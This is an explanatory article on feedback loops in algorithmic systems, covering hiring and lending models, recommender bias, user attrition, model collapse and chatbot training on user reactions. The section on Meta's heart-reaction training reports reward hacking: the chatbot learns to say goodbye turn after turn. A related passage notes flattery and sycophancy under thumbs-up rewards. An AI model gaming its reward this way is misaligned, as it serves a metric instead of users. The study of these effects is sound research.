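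Unlike the lender that underrated a group after an unlucky run of 20 loans, the employers here hold a true belief. An employer that promoted a few extra members of B as an experiment would only confirm that fewer of them were qualified. No single employer can change this, since workers invest before they know which employer they will meet. Coate and Loury also let employers revise their beliefs after each round of results, much as a company might retrain a hiring model on its staff records. Small errors in these beliefs disappear over time, but the gap between the groups remains. The gap is also inefficient, because employers would earn more if group B moved to the same equilibrium as A.

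### What a quota does to the belief

Coate and Loury then require employers to promote both groups at the same rate. If group B makes up only 5 percent of workers, employers lose least by treating A as before and promoting more of B. They promote everyone in B whose test result is unclear, and must also promote some who fail. This gives members of B less reason to become qualified, so fewer do, and employers have to promote more of those who fail. The process ends with employers promoting 21 percent of the members of B who fail the test.

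| | A qualified | B qualified | A promoted | B promoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No quota | 56% | 49% | 65% | 34% |
| With quota | 56% | 44% | 65% | 65% |

Coate and Loury call this a "patronizing" equilibrium. The quota nearly doubles group B's promotions but makes the stereotype worse. If the government removed the quota, employers would treat group B as they did before, and its promotion rate would return to 34 percent.

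Under other conditions, a quota ends the stereotype permanently, so Coate and Loury's result is not a general case against affirmative action. The quota is certain to work if raising the standard always lowers the share of workers who meet it, even after counting the extra investment a higher standard may encourage. They suggest that this condition is likely to hold when the test reveals little about investment, or when the average worker would not find investing worthwhile even with the strongest incentive. In the three-result example, the quota would have worked if at most half of group A had found investing worthwhile.

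They also compare quotas with subsidies. Paying employers to promote members of B can backfire in the same way as a quota, because employers may lower their standards too far. Paying workers when they get the better job increases the reward for becoming qualified, and a large enough payment can break the stereotype and then be phased out. But if employers never promote members of a group, those members have no reason to invest in becoming qualified, and a quota may be the only way to start. These results are theoretical and don't establish how often real employers are in either situation.

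### Stuck with the expensive lender

In *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending*, Bouyamourn and Tolbert (2025) apply a related idea to credit. They cite evidence that Black and Hispanic borrowers in the United States are more concentrated at high-cost lenders, even when their credit records are good. Their explanation involves the risk limits that many banks use to reduce the chance of a large loss.

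In an invented example, loans to two groups both earn $10 on average, and a mainstream bank accepts at most a 5 percent chance of losing more than $40 on a loan. If returns follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation can be at most

(10 + 40) / 1.645 ≈ $30.

The true standard deviation for the minority group is $25, but the bank believes it is $32, so it refuses to lend to the group. A subprime lender that earns 50 percent more on average can tolerate a standard deviation of (15 + 40) / 1.645 ≈ $33, so it lends to the group at a higher price. Because only the subprime lender sees the repayments, the mainstream bank never corrects its estimate, and the group keeps paying more although its loans are just as profitable on average.

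Bouyamourn and Tolbert prove that a limited subsidy or partial guarantee can end this trap. The support covers enough of the mainstream bank's possible losses for the bank to start lending, and is no longer needed once the bank has learned the true risk. Temporary support works here because the bank's belief is false. In Coate and Loury's equilibrium, employers' belief is true as long as they act on it, so the intervention has to change what workers do. The credit model also treats borrowers' returns as fixed. If high interest caused some of the defaults, mainstream loans would reduce the group's risk as well as reveal it.

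### When poorly served users leave

A prediction can change the default rate by changing which borrowers remain, even if no borrower becomes more or less likely to default. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) simulates a lending market in which safer borrowers are more likely to leave when interest rates rise. For example, 80 safe borrowers with a 5 percent default rate and 20 risky ones with a 40 percent rate have an overall rate of 12 percent. If half of the safe borrowers leave after a rate increase, the default rate among the rest is 16.7 percent, which could seem to justify another increase.

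Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied departures as a source of inequality between groups of users. They consider a system that its developers retrain on data from whoever still uses it. The expected number of users in group *k* changes according to

λₖ(*t* + 1) = λₖ(*t*) × ν(*R*ₖ) + *b*ₖ,

where *R*ₖ is the group's average loss, ν is the fraction of users who stay at that level of loss, and *b*ₖ is the number of newcomers.

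Suppose a voice assistant has 8,000 native and 2,000 non-native speakers as users, and each month 800 native and 200 non-native speakers join. It misunderstands native speakers 10 percent of the time and non-native speakers 40 percent of the time, and the same percentage of each group leaves every month. After one month it still has 8,000 native speakers but only 1,400 non-native ones. If the error rates stay the same, each group settles at its number of monthly newcomers divided by its monthly rate of leaving, which is 8,000 for native speakers and 500 for non-native ones. The non-native share of users falls from 20 to about 6 percent, even though the assistant is never retrained.

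Retraining makes this worse if the developers minimise the average loss. When non-native speakers are 20 percent of users, cutting their error rate by one percentage point lowers the overall rate by 0.2 points. When they are 6 percent, the same improvement lowers it by only 0.06 points, so training gives it less weight. If the non-native error rate rises to 50 percent as a result and the native rate falls to 9 percent, the non-native share of users settles at about 4 percent.

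Even two groups of equal size with equal service may not stay equal. Hashimoto and colleagues give the example of a system that must choose one value of θ for everybody, when one group wants 1 and the other wants −1. The loss is the squared distance from what the user wants, and a fraction e^(−loss) of users stay. A value of 0 treats the groups equally, but the balance is unstable if

*S* > *K*(1 − ν)/|ν′|,

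where *S* measures how strongly a small shift in the mix of users affects the groups' losses, *K* is the number of groups, and ν′ is how steeply retention falls as the loss rises. Here *S* is 4 and the right-hand side is about 3.4. If one group happens to grow slightly, the average moves towards it, more of the other group leaves, and the average moves again. In a separate simulation with two equal groups and a classifier that began by serving both well, one group had almost vanished from the data after 500 rounds.

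A model can look successful because the users it served badly have left. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two groups that start with 70 and 30 percent of the users. The group with the higher loss shrinks each round. If the model is up to date in every round, the gap between the groups' shares grows by a factor of 1.2 each time, and the smaller group is gone after six rounds. The final model is performatively stable and makes no errors on the users who remain.

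### Training for the worst-served users

Hashimoto and colleagues propose training on a worst case instead of the average, a method called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). The developer chooses the model that minimises

max E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from *Q*,

where the maximum is over every distribution *Q* within a certain distance *r* of the real data. These alternatives include ones that give much more weight to badly served users. If the smallest group to protect makes up a share α of the users, the required distance is *r* = (1/α − 1)², or 16 for a group of 20 percent. The worst-case loss is then an upper limit on the average loss of any group at least that large. The developer does not need to know who belongs to which group, which is useful because many online services have no demographic data.

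In practice, training ignores users whose loss is below a cut-off η and weights each of the others by the square of the amount by which their loss exceeds η. With η at 0.3, a user with a loss of 0.1 gets a weight of 0, one with a loss of 0.5 gets 0.04, and one with a loss of 0.9 gets 0.36.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested this on software that suggests the next word to type. They used 366,361 tweets, labelled by an earlier study's estimate of whether the writer used African-American or Standard American English. For each of five mixes of the two dialects, they trained one model with average-loss training and one with DRO. A thousand online workers each retyped ten tweets in one dialect using one of the ten systems, then rated it and said whether they would keep using it. With DRO, median satisfaction among those typing African-American English rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share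 who said they would keep using the system rose from 70 to 85 percent. Both figures fell slightly among those typing Standard American English.

The ratings came from real users, but the researchers simulated the departures in later rounds by feeding the answers into their equation, since a live experiment would have cost too much. The workers also typed assigned tweets, regardless of their own dialect. The study therefore shows that worst-case training can improve the service for a minority, but only suggests that this would keep the minority from shrinking.

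### Criticism of worst-case training

Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledged that their method can mistake bad data for a neglected minority, because both produce high losses. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) found that this was a serious problem on real data. They compared ordinary training with two versions of DRO on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Both versions were less accurate than ordinary training, on average and for the worst-served demographic group, and their accuracy fluctuated widely during training. After the researchers removed the 1,000 hardest of the 5,049 examples, DRO became accurate and stable. When they then gave 20 percent of the remaining examples the wrong label, DRO's performance dropped sharply again, while that of ordinary training fell only a little.

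Their fix, DORO, discards a small fraction of the examples with the highest losses and applies worst-case training to the rest. It improved both accuracy and stability in their experiments. But the developer has to guess how much of the data is bad. If the developer guesses 5 percent and a very badly served group makes up 3 percent of users, DORO may discard examples from the group it should protect.

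*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) makes a broader criticism of a closely related method that measures distance between distributions differently. The alternative distributions used in that method include many changes unrelated to the mix of groups, such as corrupted features or outcomes within one group. These changes can determine the worst case, and the guarantee then provides little information about how the model would perform if the mix of groups changed.

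Jin and colleagues show that repeated worst-case training may also never settle. In their example, two groups want 1 and −1, and each grows when θ moves towards it. DRO prioritises whichever group is currently worse off, so θ alternates between 0.2 and −0.2, and each group's share of the users alternates between 60 and 40 percent. This is better than losing a group, but ordinary training would have left the shares unchanged here. Jin and colleagues propose a gentler correction that adds the squares of the groups' losses to the training objective, so that a badly served group gains weight gradually. They prove that this method converges if users react weakly enough to the model, and a stronger correction requires a weaker reaction. They tested it with simulated reactions.

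Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using their method for loans, criminal justice or admissions. The people with the highest losses in these systems may not belong to the groups that have suffered past discrimination.

### Evidence from platforms

The best recent evidence on users leaving a platform comes from music streaming. *Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 410 million interactions on a commercial platform. It counted users as "niche-heavy" if at least 70 percent of their listening was to less popular items, and as having left after 30 days without activity. Nearly half of the niche-heavy users left, compared with a quarter of those who mostly chose popular items. Users who left also tended to click on items lower in the recommendation list, which suggests the system ranked their preferred music poorly.

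Shashidhar and colleagues explain this with a model in which the recommender adapts quickly and users change their habits slowly. Once the favoured group's share of users exceeds a threshold, the other group eventually leaves. The threshold depends on how easily the recommender can tell the groups apart, and if their characteristics are different enough, both groups stay whatever their sizes. In the main simulation the threshold was 35 percent, so the less favoured group left even when the two were equal in size, but both stayed when the favoured group was 25 percent of users.

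The threshold can also move. In one simulation with equal groups, visits from both rose at first because the threshold was 53 percent. When it dropped to 49 percent, the trend reversed, and one group eventually left. A company that monitored only the early rounds would have seen no sign of this problem.

The researchers' model, fitted to the streaming data, predicted that niche listeners would leave. This shows only that the data are consistent with a feedback loop, because people with unusual tastes might use several services and drop any one of them more readily, however well it served them. A stronger test would improve the recommendations for a randomly chosen group of niche listeners and check whether they stayed at a higher rate than other niche listeners.

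Poor treatment does not always drive people away. *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026) followed drivers on an online platform where a disparity between minority and other drivers narrowed as they built up reviews. The gap could have narrowed because the minority drivers who did worst had quit, making the remaining ones look better. To test this, the researchers checked the drivers' profiles in December 2018 for new reviews. Minority drivers overall were less likely to have stopped than others, and minority newcomers were not significantly more likely to have left than other newcomers. The disadvantage came from other people's choices rather than a model's errors, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a badly treated group will shrink.

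A company that wants to keep its users needs to know what makes them leave. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) showed in theory that a group can still shrink if the company equalises some other quantity across groups. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026) studied matching platforms, where unpopular users tend to leave because they get few matches. In tests with data from a large online-dating service, a ranking method that optimised directly for retention kept significantly more users than methods that maximised matches or fairness.

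## Learning from data the system helped to create

A recommender also shapes the data it collects from the users who stay. They can click only on what the system shows them, so its record of their tastes depends partly on its earlier recommendations.

### Exposure, clicks and retraining

The loop begins when a recommender shows some items more often than others. Users click only on what they see, so an item that few people saw will have few clicks, however good it is. When the developers retrain the recommender on those clicks, it shows the items with many clicks even more often and the rest less often.

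Suppose a music service has two new songs, A and B, and 10 percent of the people who see either song click on it. The service has 1,000 places a week to divide between them. In the first week, A happens to get 600 and B 400. After that, the service divides the places in proportion to the square of each song's clicks in the previous week, a simple way to represent a ranking that favours whichever song is ahead.

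| Week | A: places → clicks | B: places → clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 → 60 | 400 → 40 |
| 2 | 692 → 69 | 308 → 31 |
| 3 | 835 → 84 | 165 → 16 |
| 4 | 962 → 96 | 38 → 4 |
| 5 | 998 → 100 | 2 → 0 |

By week 5, B has almost disappeared, although listeners like it as much as A. If the service had allocated places in proportion to the clicks themselves, the split would have stayed at 600 to 400 on average, like the patrols in two districts with equal crime. If it had divided each song's clicks by its places, it would have found a click rate of 10 percent for both after one week and treated them equally.

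That correction is harder on a real page because an item's click rate also depends on its position, and an item nobody has seen has no click rate.

### Whose tastes the loop follows

In simulations summarised in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), feedback made popular items more popular and unpopular items even less popular. In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020), Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues also asked whether this feedback loop affects some users more than others. They used a public dataset of about a million film ratings from 6,040 people. Women were 28 percent of the users and gave 25 percent of the ratings.

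The researchers ran 20 rounds with each of three recommendation algorithms. In each round, they trained the algorithm on 80 percent of the ratings and produced a list of films for each user. Simulated users then picked films from their lists and were more likely to pick those near the top. The researchers added these picks to the users' records for the next round.

The average popularity of the recommended films rose with all three algorithms. Mansoury and colleagues explain this with a short calculation. Let *P* be the average popularity of the films in the data, and suppose that the recommended films exceed it by θ. Adding *K* picks to *N* existing ratings changes the average to

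*P* + *K*θ / (*N* + *K*).

With 1,000 ratings, 100 picks and a θ of 30, the average rises by 2.7. It keeps rising as long as the algorithm favours popular films, but each increase gets smaller as the data grow, unless *K* or θ grows too.

To compare men and women, the researchers described each user's record as a mix of genres and measured how far that mix moved from its starting point. Women's records moved significantly further than men's under every algorithm. Women's records became more like the original average for all users, which mostly reflected men's ratings, and the difference between men's and women's records shrank. A woman's later recommendations would therefore rely on a record that described her tastes less well.

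This simulation changed users' records, not anyone's actual tastes. The simulated users chose films by their position in the list, so they could not skip a highly ranked film they would have disliked. Real users can, which should slow the drift. Women also started with shorter records, averaging 144 ratings compared with 174 for men, so each new film could change their genre mix more. This may account for part of the difference.

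### Five loops in one recommender

Recommendations can affect more than popularity. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform with 1,000 users in two groups and a single item, such as a video. Each user has a true level of interest in the video between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.7 in group 1 and 0.3 in group 2. The system predicts whether a user will click from the share of similar recommendations they clicked in the past. It recommends the video if the predicted chance is above 0.5, then retrains on the result. The researchers simulated each of their five feedback loops separately.

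| Loop | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Users who do not get the recommendation leave, and newcomers tend to join the larger group | Group 2 fell from 504 users to 89 |
| Individual | The recommendation raises a user's interest, and its absence lowers it | Interests became extreme, and the gap between the groups grew |
| Feature | The groups are equally interested, but the records understate group 2's interest by 0.2 | New clicks corrected the records, and the error disappeared |
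| Model | The system starts with no useful information and learns only from users who got the recommendation | Predictions soon became accurate for group 1, but much later for group 2 |
| Outcome | The recommendation changes the chance of a click by 20 percent | Predictions settled about 0.2 above true interest for group 1 and 0.2 below it for group 2 |

In the model loop, the system learned about group 2 only because noise in the data put a few of its members above the threshold, a kind of accidental exploration.

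In the outcome loop, the system predicted clicks correctly, but its own recommendations had influenced those clicks, so they no longer matched people's interests. Its accuracy hid the error, as with the lender whose forecasts raised the default rate.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. For example, real users don't all leave after missing one recommendation, and a real platform would have several loops at once.

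### Few fixes tested over repeated rounds

Because each round changes the data for the next, a fix that works at first can fail later. Testing it properly means retraining the model several times or trying the fix on live users. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, screened 347 papers and found 24 that had tested a fix in either of these ways. Of those, 22 were about recommenders, and only six of the 22 measured both fairness and performance.

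Of the 24 studies, 13 measured only performance, often by the share of recommendations that users clicked, and four measured only fairness. The imbalance was greatest among the seven studies that relied entirely on live trials, six of which measured only performance. The best evidence from real users is therefore mostly about whether a fix keeps them clicking, with much less about whether it reduces a disparity.

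The review probably missed some relevant work, since it searched two computing databases and a preprint server, and companies do not publish every trial. Its strict criteria also explain only part of the small number. Stoecker and colleagues cite an earlier survey of popularity bias in which 115 of 127 studies tested their methods without updating the model. They also note that a popularity loop can be useful when it brings a good item to more people, so a fall in the popularity of recommended items does not prove that a fix worked.

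### When a model labels its own training data

A recommender learns from users' clicks on the items it recommended. Sometimes a system's output itself becomes training data. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) gives the example of photo-tagging software. Some people use it to tag their photos before posting them online, and the developers later collect the tagged photos to train the next version.

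Suppose that a model cannot distinguish between 100 photos of female health workers, and that people have labelled 60 of them "nurse" and 40 "doctor". If the model always picks the likeliest label, it will call every similar woman a nurse, which turns a 60/40 split into 100/0. This is also the most accurate choice available. It is right 60 percent of the time, while picking labels at random with 60/40 odds would be right only

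0.6² + 0.4² = 52 percent

of the time. So a developer who selects models for accuracy will tend to prefer the one that never says "doctor". If 100 of its labels join the original 100, the new dataset is 80 percent nurses.

By contrast, a model that samples its answers outputs "nurse" 60 percent of the time and "doctor" 40 percent, so on average its labels leave the dataset's split unchanged, including any error already in it.

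Language models can also do something in between, using a setting called temperature. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) explains that a temperature below 1 makes likely outputs likelier still. In mathematical terms, the model raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5 this means squaring them, so 60 percent becomes

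0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 69 percent.

If each new model learned only from the previous model's output, the share would rise to 84, 96 and then almost 100 percent, as song A's share of the places did.

### A limit on amplification

Taori and Hashimoto call a model "uniformly faithful" if the bias in its outputs stays close to the bias in its training data. Suppose it adds at most δ to that bias, and that every round brings *m* new examples from people and *k* from the model. Their theorem then limits the model's total excess bias, *b*, to

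*b* ≤ δ(*m* + *k*) / *m*.

The formula comes from the worst case after many rounds, when a fraction *k*/(*m* + *k*) of the training data carries the model's excess bias and the model adds δ again, so *b* = δ + *bk*/(*m* + *k*). Solving for *b* gives the limit, which is 5δ if the model produces 80 percent of the new labels and 2δ if it produces half. The theorem assumes that people keep supplying the same kind of data as before and that δ does not grow with the dataset.

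Taori and Hashimoto first tested this on a set of images, half of which showed dogs. After about 90 rounds in which the model supplied 80 percent of the new labels, the share of images it classified as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. The classifier always picked the most likely label, but it behaved almost as if it were drawing labels at random according to their probabilities. Networks that fit their training labels very closely often reproduce a similar mix of labels on ambiguous new images, even without deliberate randomness.

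In a second test, the model labelled photos of people doing various activities. Among activities with more women than men, women made up 70 percent of the people in the original data. The first model already predicted women 90 percent of the time, so δ was large and the theorem gave no useful limit. After 16 rounds, that share was 97 percent when the model supplied 80 percent of the labels, and 95 percent when it supplied half. Most of the increase therefore came from the first model, before any feedback. For activities with more men, the predictions shifted toward men.

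In the third test, GPT-2, an early language model, completed sentences. The researchers compared sampling with beam search, which looks for one of the most likely complete answers. They counted quotation marks as a rough measure of repetitive text. The average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 per answer with sampling, but from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search, which was more than the limit predicted. Beam search also reduced the share of toxic answers by about three points, to 11.5 percent. Since 23 percent of the human-written endings were toxic, the first model was already producing toxic answers less often than people did, and the loop widened that gap. Amplification can thus move a model further from its data in a direction that many people would welcome.

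### Repeated training on generated text

Developers now often deliberately train models on AI-generated text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such text over-represents majority patterns, and that each round of training on it compounds the effect. Repeated training on generated text can cause "model collapse", in which a model gradually loses the rarer parts of its original data.

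Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether social biases grow as well. They trained a small language model on 27,752 human-written biographies covering 28 professions, then retrained it for five rounds on biographies it had written. Their main measure was the gap between men and women in how often the model correctly identified a person's profession. When each generated biography began with a few words from a real one, the gap rose from 13.2 to 19.4 on their scale. Meanwhile, the model became better at predicting its training text, so a developer who tracked only that measure would have thought the model was improving.

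But that number is a weak test here, because the model was trained on its own text, which became easier to predict. On a general knowledge test, the model's score fell from 42 to 32 percent over the same five rounds. The gap also did not grow steadily in every version of the experiment. When the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three real examples, the gap rose to 18.8 in the second round and then fell to 13.5 by the fifth. By then the model had become noticeably worse at identifying professions overall, so the smaller gap was hardly an improvement. Proskurina and colleagues caution that larger models may behave differently.

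Similar drift can occur in images. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) reports that men made up 53 percent of the patients in a set of real medical images. After a model had trained on its own output for four generations, men made up 70 percent of the patients in the images it generated.

How quickly a language model loses variety depends partly on how the software makes random choices. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, retrained one model for three rounds on its own text. When every round used the same random seed (the number that starts a computer's sequence of random choices), the share of four-word phrases that were unique fell from 98 to 15 percent. The software had also given every text in a batch the same random choices. Words that these choices happened to favour became more likely through training, so the same choices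 favoured them by a larger margin in the next round.

Giving each text its own seed prevented this. Seven models that had lost most of their variety with the shared seed kept at least 98 percent of their phrases unique. Sampling therefore protects variety only if the random choices are independent. Even with separate seeds, five of the eight models that Liu and Han studied drifted slowly and three became incoherent. They also found signs of the shared-seed problem in the published data from another collapse experiment, so some reports of rapid collapse may overstate the danger.

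The decline may also be slower in practice for other reasons. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites arguments that severe collapse depends on strong assumptions and that collapse may be milder under realistic conditions. One such assumption is that no new human data arrive. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) found that including 10 percent real data in each round generally improved performance. Dividing the data among several different models also helped, and it helped more as the number of rounds increased.

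### People who learn from a biased AI

Human data is a weaker safeguard if AI has already influenced the people who produce it. Glickman and Sharot studied this possibility in experiments with 1,401 participants (*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024).

In the first experiment, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53 percent of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition model on these 5,000 judgements, and it chose "more sad" for 65 percent of new sets.

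They then asked a new group of 50 people to do the same task alongside the model. For each set, people gave an answer, saw the model's answer and could then change their own. The important measure was the first answer. When working alone, people had answered "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time. With the model, their first answers were "more sad" 56.3 percent of the time overall and 61.4 percent in the final block of trials.

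The model amplified the bias for much the same reason as the photo tagger. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct labels with a three-point bias added, its own bias was also three points. When they added the same bias to random labels, the faces were no help in predicting the labels, and the model answered "more sad" every time. People's judgements were between these extremes, since they were right only 63 percent of the time.

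People did not amplify the bias in the same way. A group that learned from the first participants' judgements chose "more sad" 54.8 percent of the time, which was not significantly different from the original 53 percent. People who then saw this group's answers as they worked showed no significant change.

Both the answers and the AI label affected how biased participants became. When the researchers presented the model's answers as another person's, participants still became more biased, but reached only 55.3 percent in the final block. When the researchers presented human answers as an AI's, the figure was 54.6 percent.

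Another experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When the researchers asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85 percent of the pictures showed White men. The researchers showed some of these pictures to 100 people. Before and after, they asked each person to choose who was most likely to be a financial manager from six faces of different races and genders. White men's share of the choices rose from 32.4 to 38.2 percent. It did not rise significantly in a comparison group that saw abstract patterns instead.

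These experiments measured changes over a short period, and Glickman and Sharot do not know how long the changes last. They also did not retrain the AI on the judgements of people it had influenced, so they demonstrated each link of the loop, from people to AI and from AI to other people, but not what happens after many rounds.

An accurate AI had the opposite effect. In another task, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right, and worked in turn with three algorithms. One was always correct, another overestimated by about 25 points, and the third made random errors. People again gave their own estimates before seeing the algorithm's. Their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points with the accurate algorithm. With the biased one, their average overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points, and the random errors had no significant effect. In longer follow-up experiments,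 the accurate algorithm reduced people's errors by 3.6 points, while the biased one produced an overestimate of 5.0 points. Participants in the main experiment thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two had influenced them equally by the researchers' measures.

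## Training chatbots on user reactions, and whose reactions count

Developers also train chatbots directly on people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid annotators compare pairs of replies and choose the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score higher. But annotators follow written guidelines, and they may not want the same things from a chatbot as its users do. Users' reactions come from the people the product is for, and the company behind a popular chatbot can collect huge numbers of them, but it cannot choose who reacts or which replies they react to.

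### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained versions of its Meta AI chatbot on heart reactions, which users leave by holding a finger on a message and choosing a heart.

The researchers first looked for a signal that was plentiful enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and related to long-term satisfaction. Among new users, a 10-point higher rate of hearts on the first day went with 8 percent higher odds of using the chatbot in the second week. For thumbs-up the figure was 5 percent, while a higher rate of thumbs-down went with 7 percent lower odds. These are only correlations. People who liked the chatbot from the start may both leave more hearts and come back more often.

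Han and colleagues then trained a reward model to estimate the probability that a reply will get a heart. Users left hearts on only about 0.1 percent of messages, so a model could be right about 99.9 percent of the time by always predicting "no heart". To avoid this, they built a training set of a million replies in which 10 percent had hearts. The resulting model had an AUC of 0.85, where 0.5 would be random ranking.

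Meta also tested whether the model could predict the behaviour of users as a whole. For ten versions of the chatbot, it averaged the model's scores on 10,000 fixed prompts and compared them with the change in hearts when real users tried each version. The correlation was 0.95, so Meta could estimate before a release whether users would leave more hearts or fewer. But it had not trained any of those versions to earn hearts, and the scores may predict less well once a chatbot is trained to raise them.

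The reward model was also poor at telling true replies from false ones, and it gave low scores to appropriate refusals because users rarely give a heart to a chatbot that turns down their request. Han and colleagues therefore combined it with two reward models based on annotators' judgements, one for helpfulness and one for safety. In training, the chatbot wrote four replies to each prompt and learned from the one with the highest combined score, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The weights were always 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, while the weight for hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

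| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies in a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The live test randomly assigned users to the three versions and covered at least a million prompts for each. Hearts were rare, so a 28 percent increase meant going from about 1,000 per million replies to 1,280. Given the margin of error, the increase could be anywhere from about 1 to 19 percent for the moderate version and from 19 to 37 percent for the aggressive version.

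Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but they did not get longer. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

### Rewarding the end of the conversation

The rise in goodbyes is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward without serving the reward's purpose. Users often leave a heart on the last message of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. The reward model learned this pattern, and training made goodbyes more common. One reply to a greeting thanked the user for the chat and wished them a wonderful day. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, especially when the user's message was unclear.

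Han and colleagues considered the moderate version better balanced. They suggested a future version could reward hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, which would allow a goodbye where the user expects one. They did not report whether people who used the new versions were more likely to return. The earlier link between hearts and return visits is weak evidence that they were, because it came from a chatbot that was not trained to attract hearts.

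Meta's later work on character chatbots used reactions more cautiously. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that a reward model rated the twelfth version's replies higher than the comparison model's 70.7 percent of the time, but engagement among real users fell. The developers now treat a win rate above 65 percent as a warning. Trained annotators supply the main reward, and predictions of whether users will give a thumbs-up or keep chatting only help to rank candidate replies for the training data.

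The developers had several reasons for this demotion. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed greatly between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict reactions by recognising the activity and ignoring the quality of the reply. It could also predict them from the user's mood earlier in the conversation. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up near the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The developers compare this to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT after an update in April 2025.

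Correcting the reward model may not be enough, because the logged conversations also influence training. In one test, the developers removed all emojis from the replies before the reward model scored them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot imitated the style of earlier turns. A habit of one version can therefore pass to the next through the chat logs, even if training doesn't reward it.

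### Evidence that feedback helps

User feedback can still contain useful information despite these failures. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested comments that users write during a conversation, such as "that's the wrong library". They created 2,000 flawed answers by planting four types of error in good answers to 500 difficult questions, for example by swapping cause and effect or leaving out an essential condition. A language model then tried to improve each flawed answer, with and without a simulated user's comment explaining how to fix it. The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 complaints from real conversations.

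| Problems fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 80.8% |
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

Even a comment that said only that the answer was wrong, the closest equivalent to a thumbs-down, raised the share of planted errors fixed. The increase was 3 percentage points for the larger model and 10 for the smaller one.

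Earlier research had concluded that such feedback was too noisy to be very useful, but it relied on a model to compare the answers written with and without feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested that method on cases where only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem, so one choice was clearly right. When judging the larger model's answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly in 54.6 percent of cases with planted errors and only 34 percent of those with real complaints. It tended to favour changes in style over corrections of substance. Models were also less accurate when judging problems they had been unable to fix without help. A company that uses a model to judge the value of feedback could therefore discard the information its models lack.

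The results for planted errors are much more reliable than those for real complaints. People's agreement with the automatic decisions on which problems were fixed had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real complaints, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The study also used feedback to revise individual answers rather than to train a model, and written comments contain far more detail than a heart reaction.

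Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had to leave out about half of the real comments because they did not apply to other users. For example, someone might ask for a pasta recipe and then complain that it isn't vegan. The complaint is useful for helping that person, but a chatbot should not learn from it to give everyone vegan recipes.

### When some users react less

Feedback can accurately reflect the people who give it and still misrepresent everyone else. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 users, 20 percent of whom belong to a minority group. In one week, 4 percent of the majority react to a reply, but only 1 percent of the minority do. The company receives 320 reactions from the majority and 20 from the minority, so the minority supplies about 6 percent of the feedback.

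Now suppose each reaction is a choice between a casual style and a formal one. Among the majority, 60 percent prefer the casual style, but 90 percent of the minority prefer the formal one. Across all users this is an exact tie, since

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5.

Among the reactions, though, the casual style leads 194 to 146 (57 to 43 percent). As with approved loans, more data of the same kind would not correct this.

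The company could restore the tie by counting each minority reaction four times. Li and colleagues used this kind of weighting, based on selection probability, in their hiring study. But it would work only if the company knew which users belonged to the group and the 20 people who reacted resembled the 1,980 who did not.

If the company trains on the unweighted reactions, its chatbot becomes more casual. Minority users who dislike this may react even less or leave, like the non-native speakers who gave up on the voice assistant.

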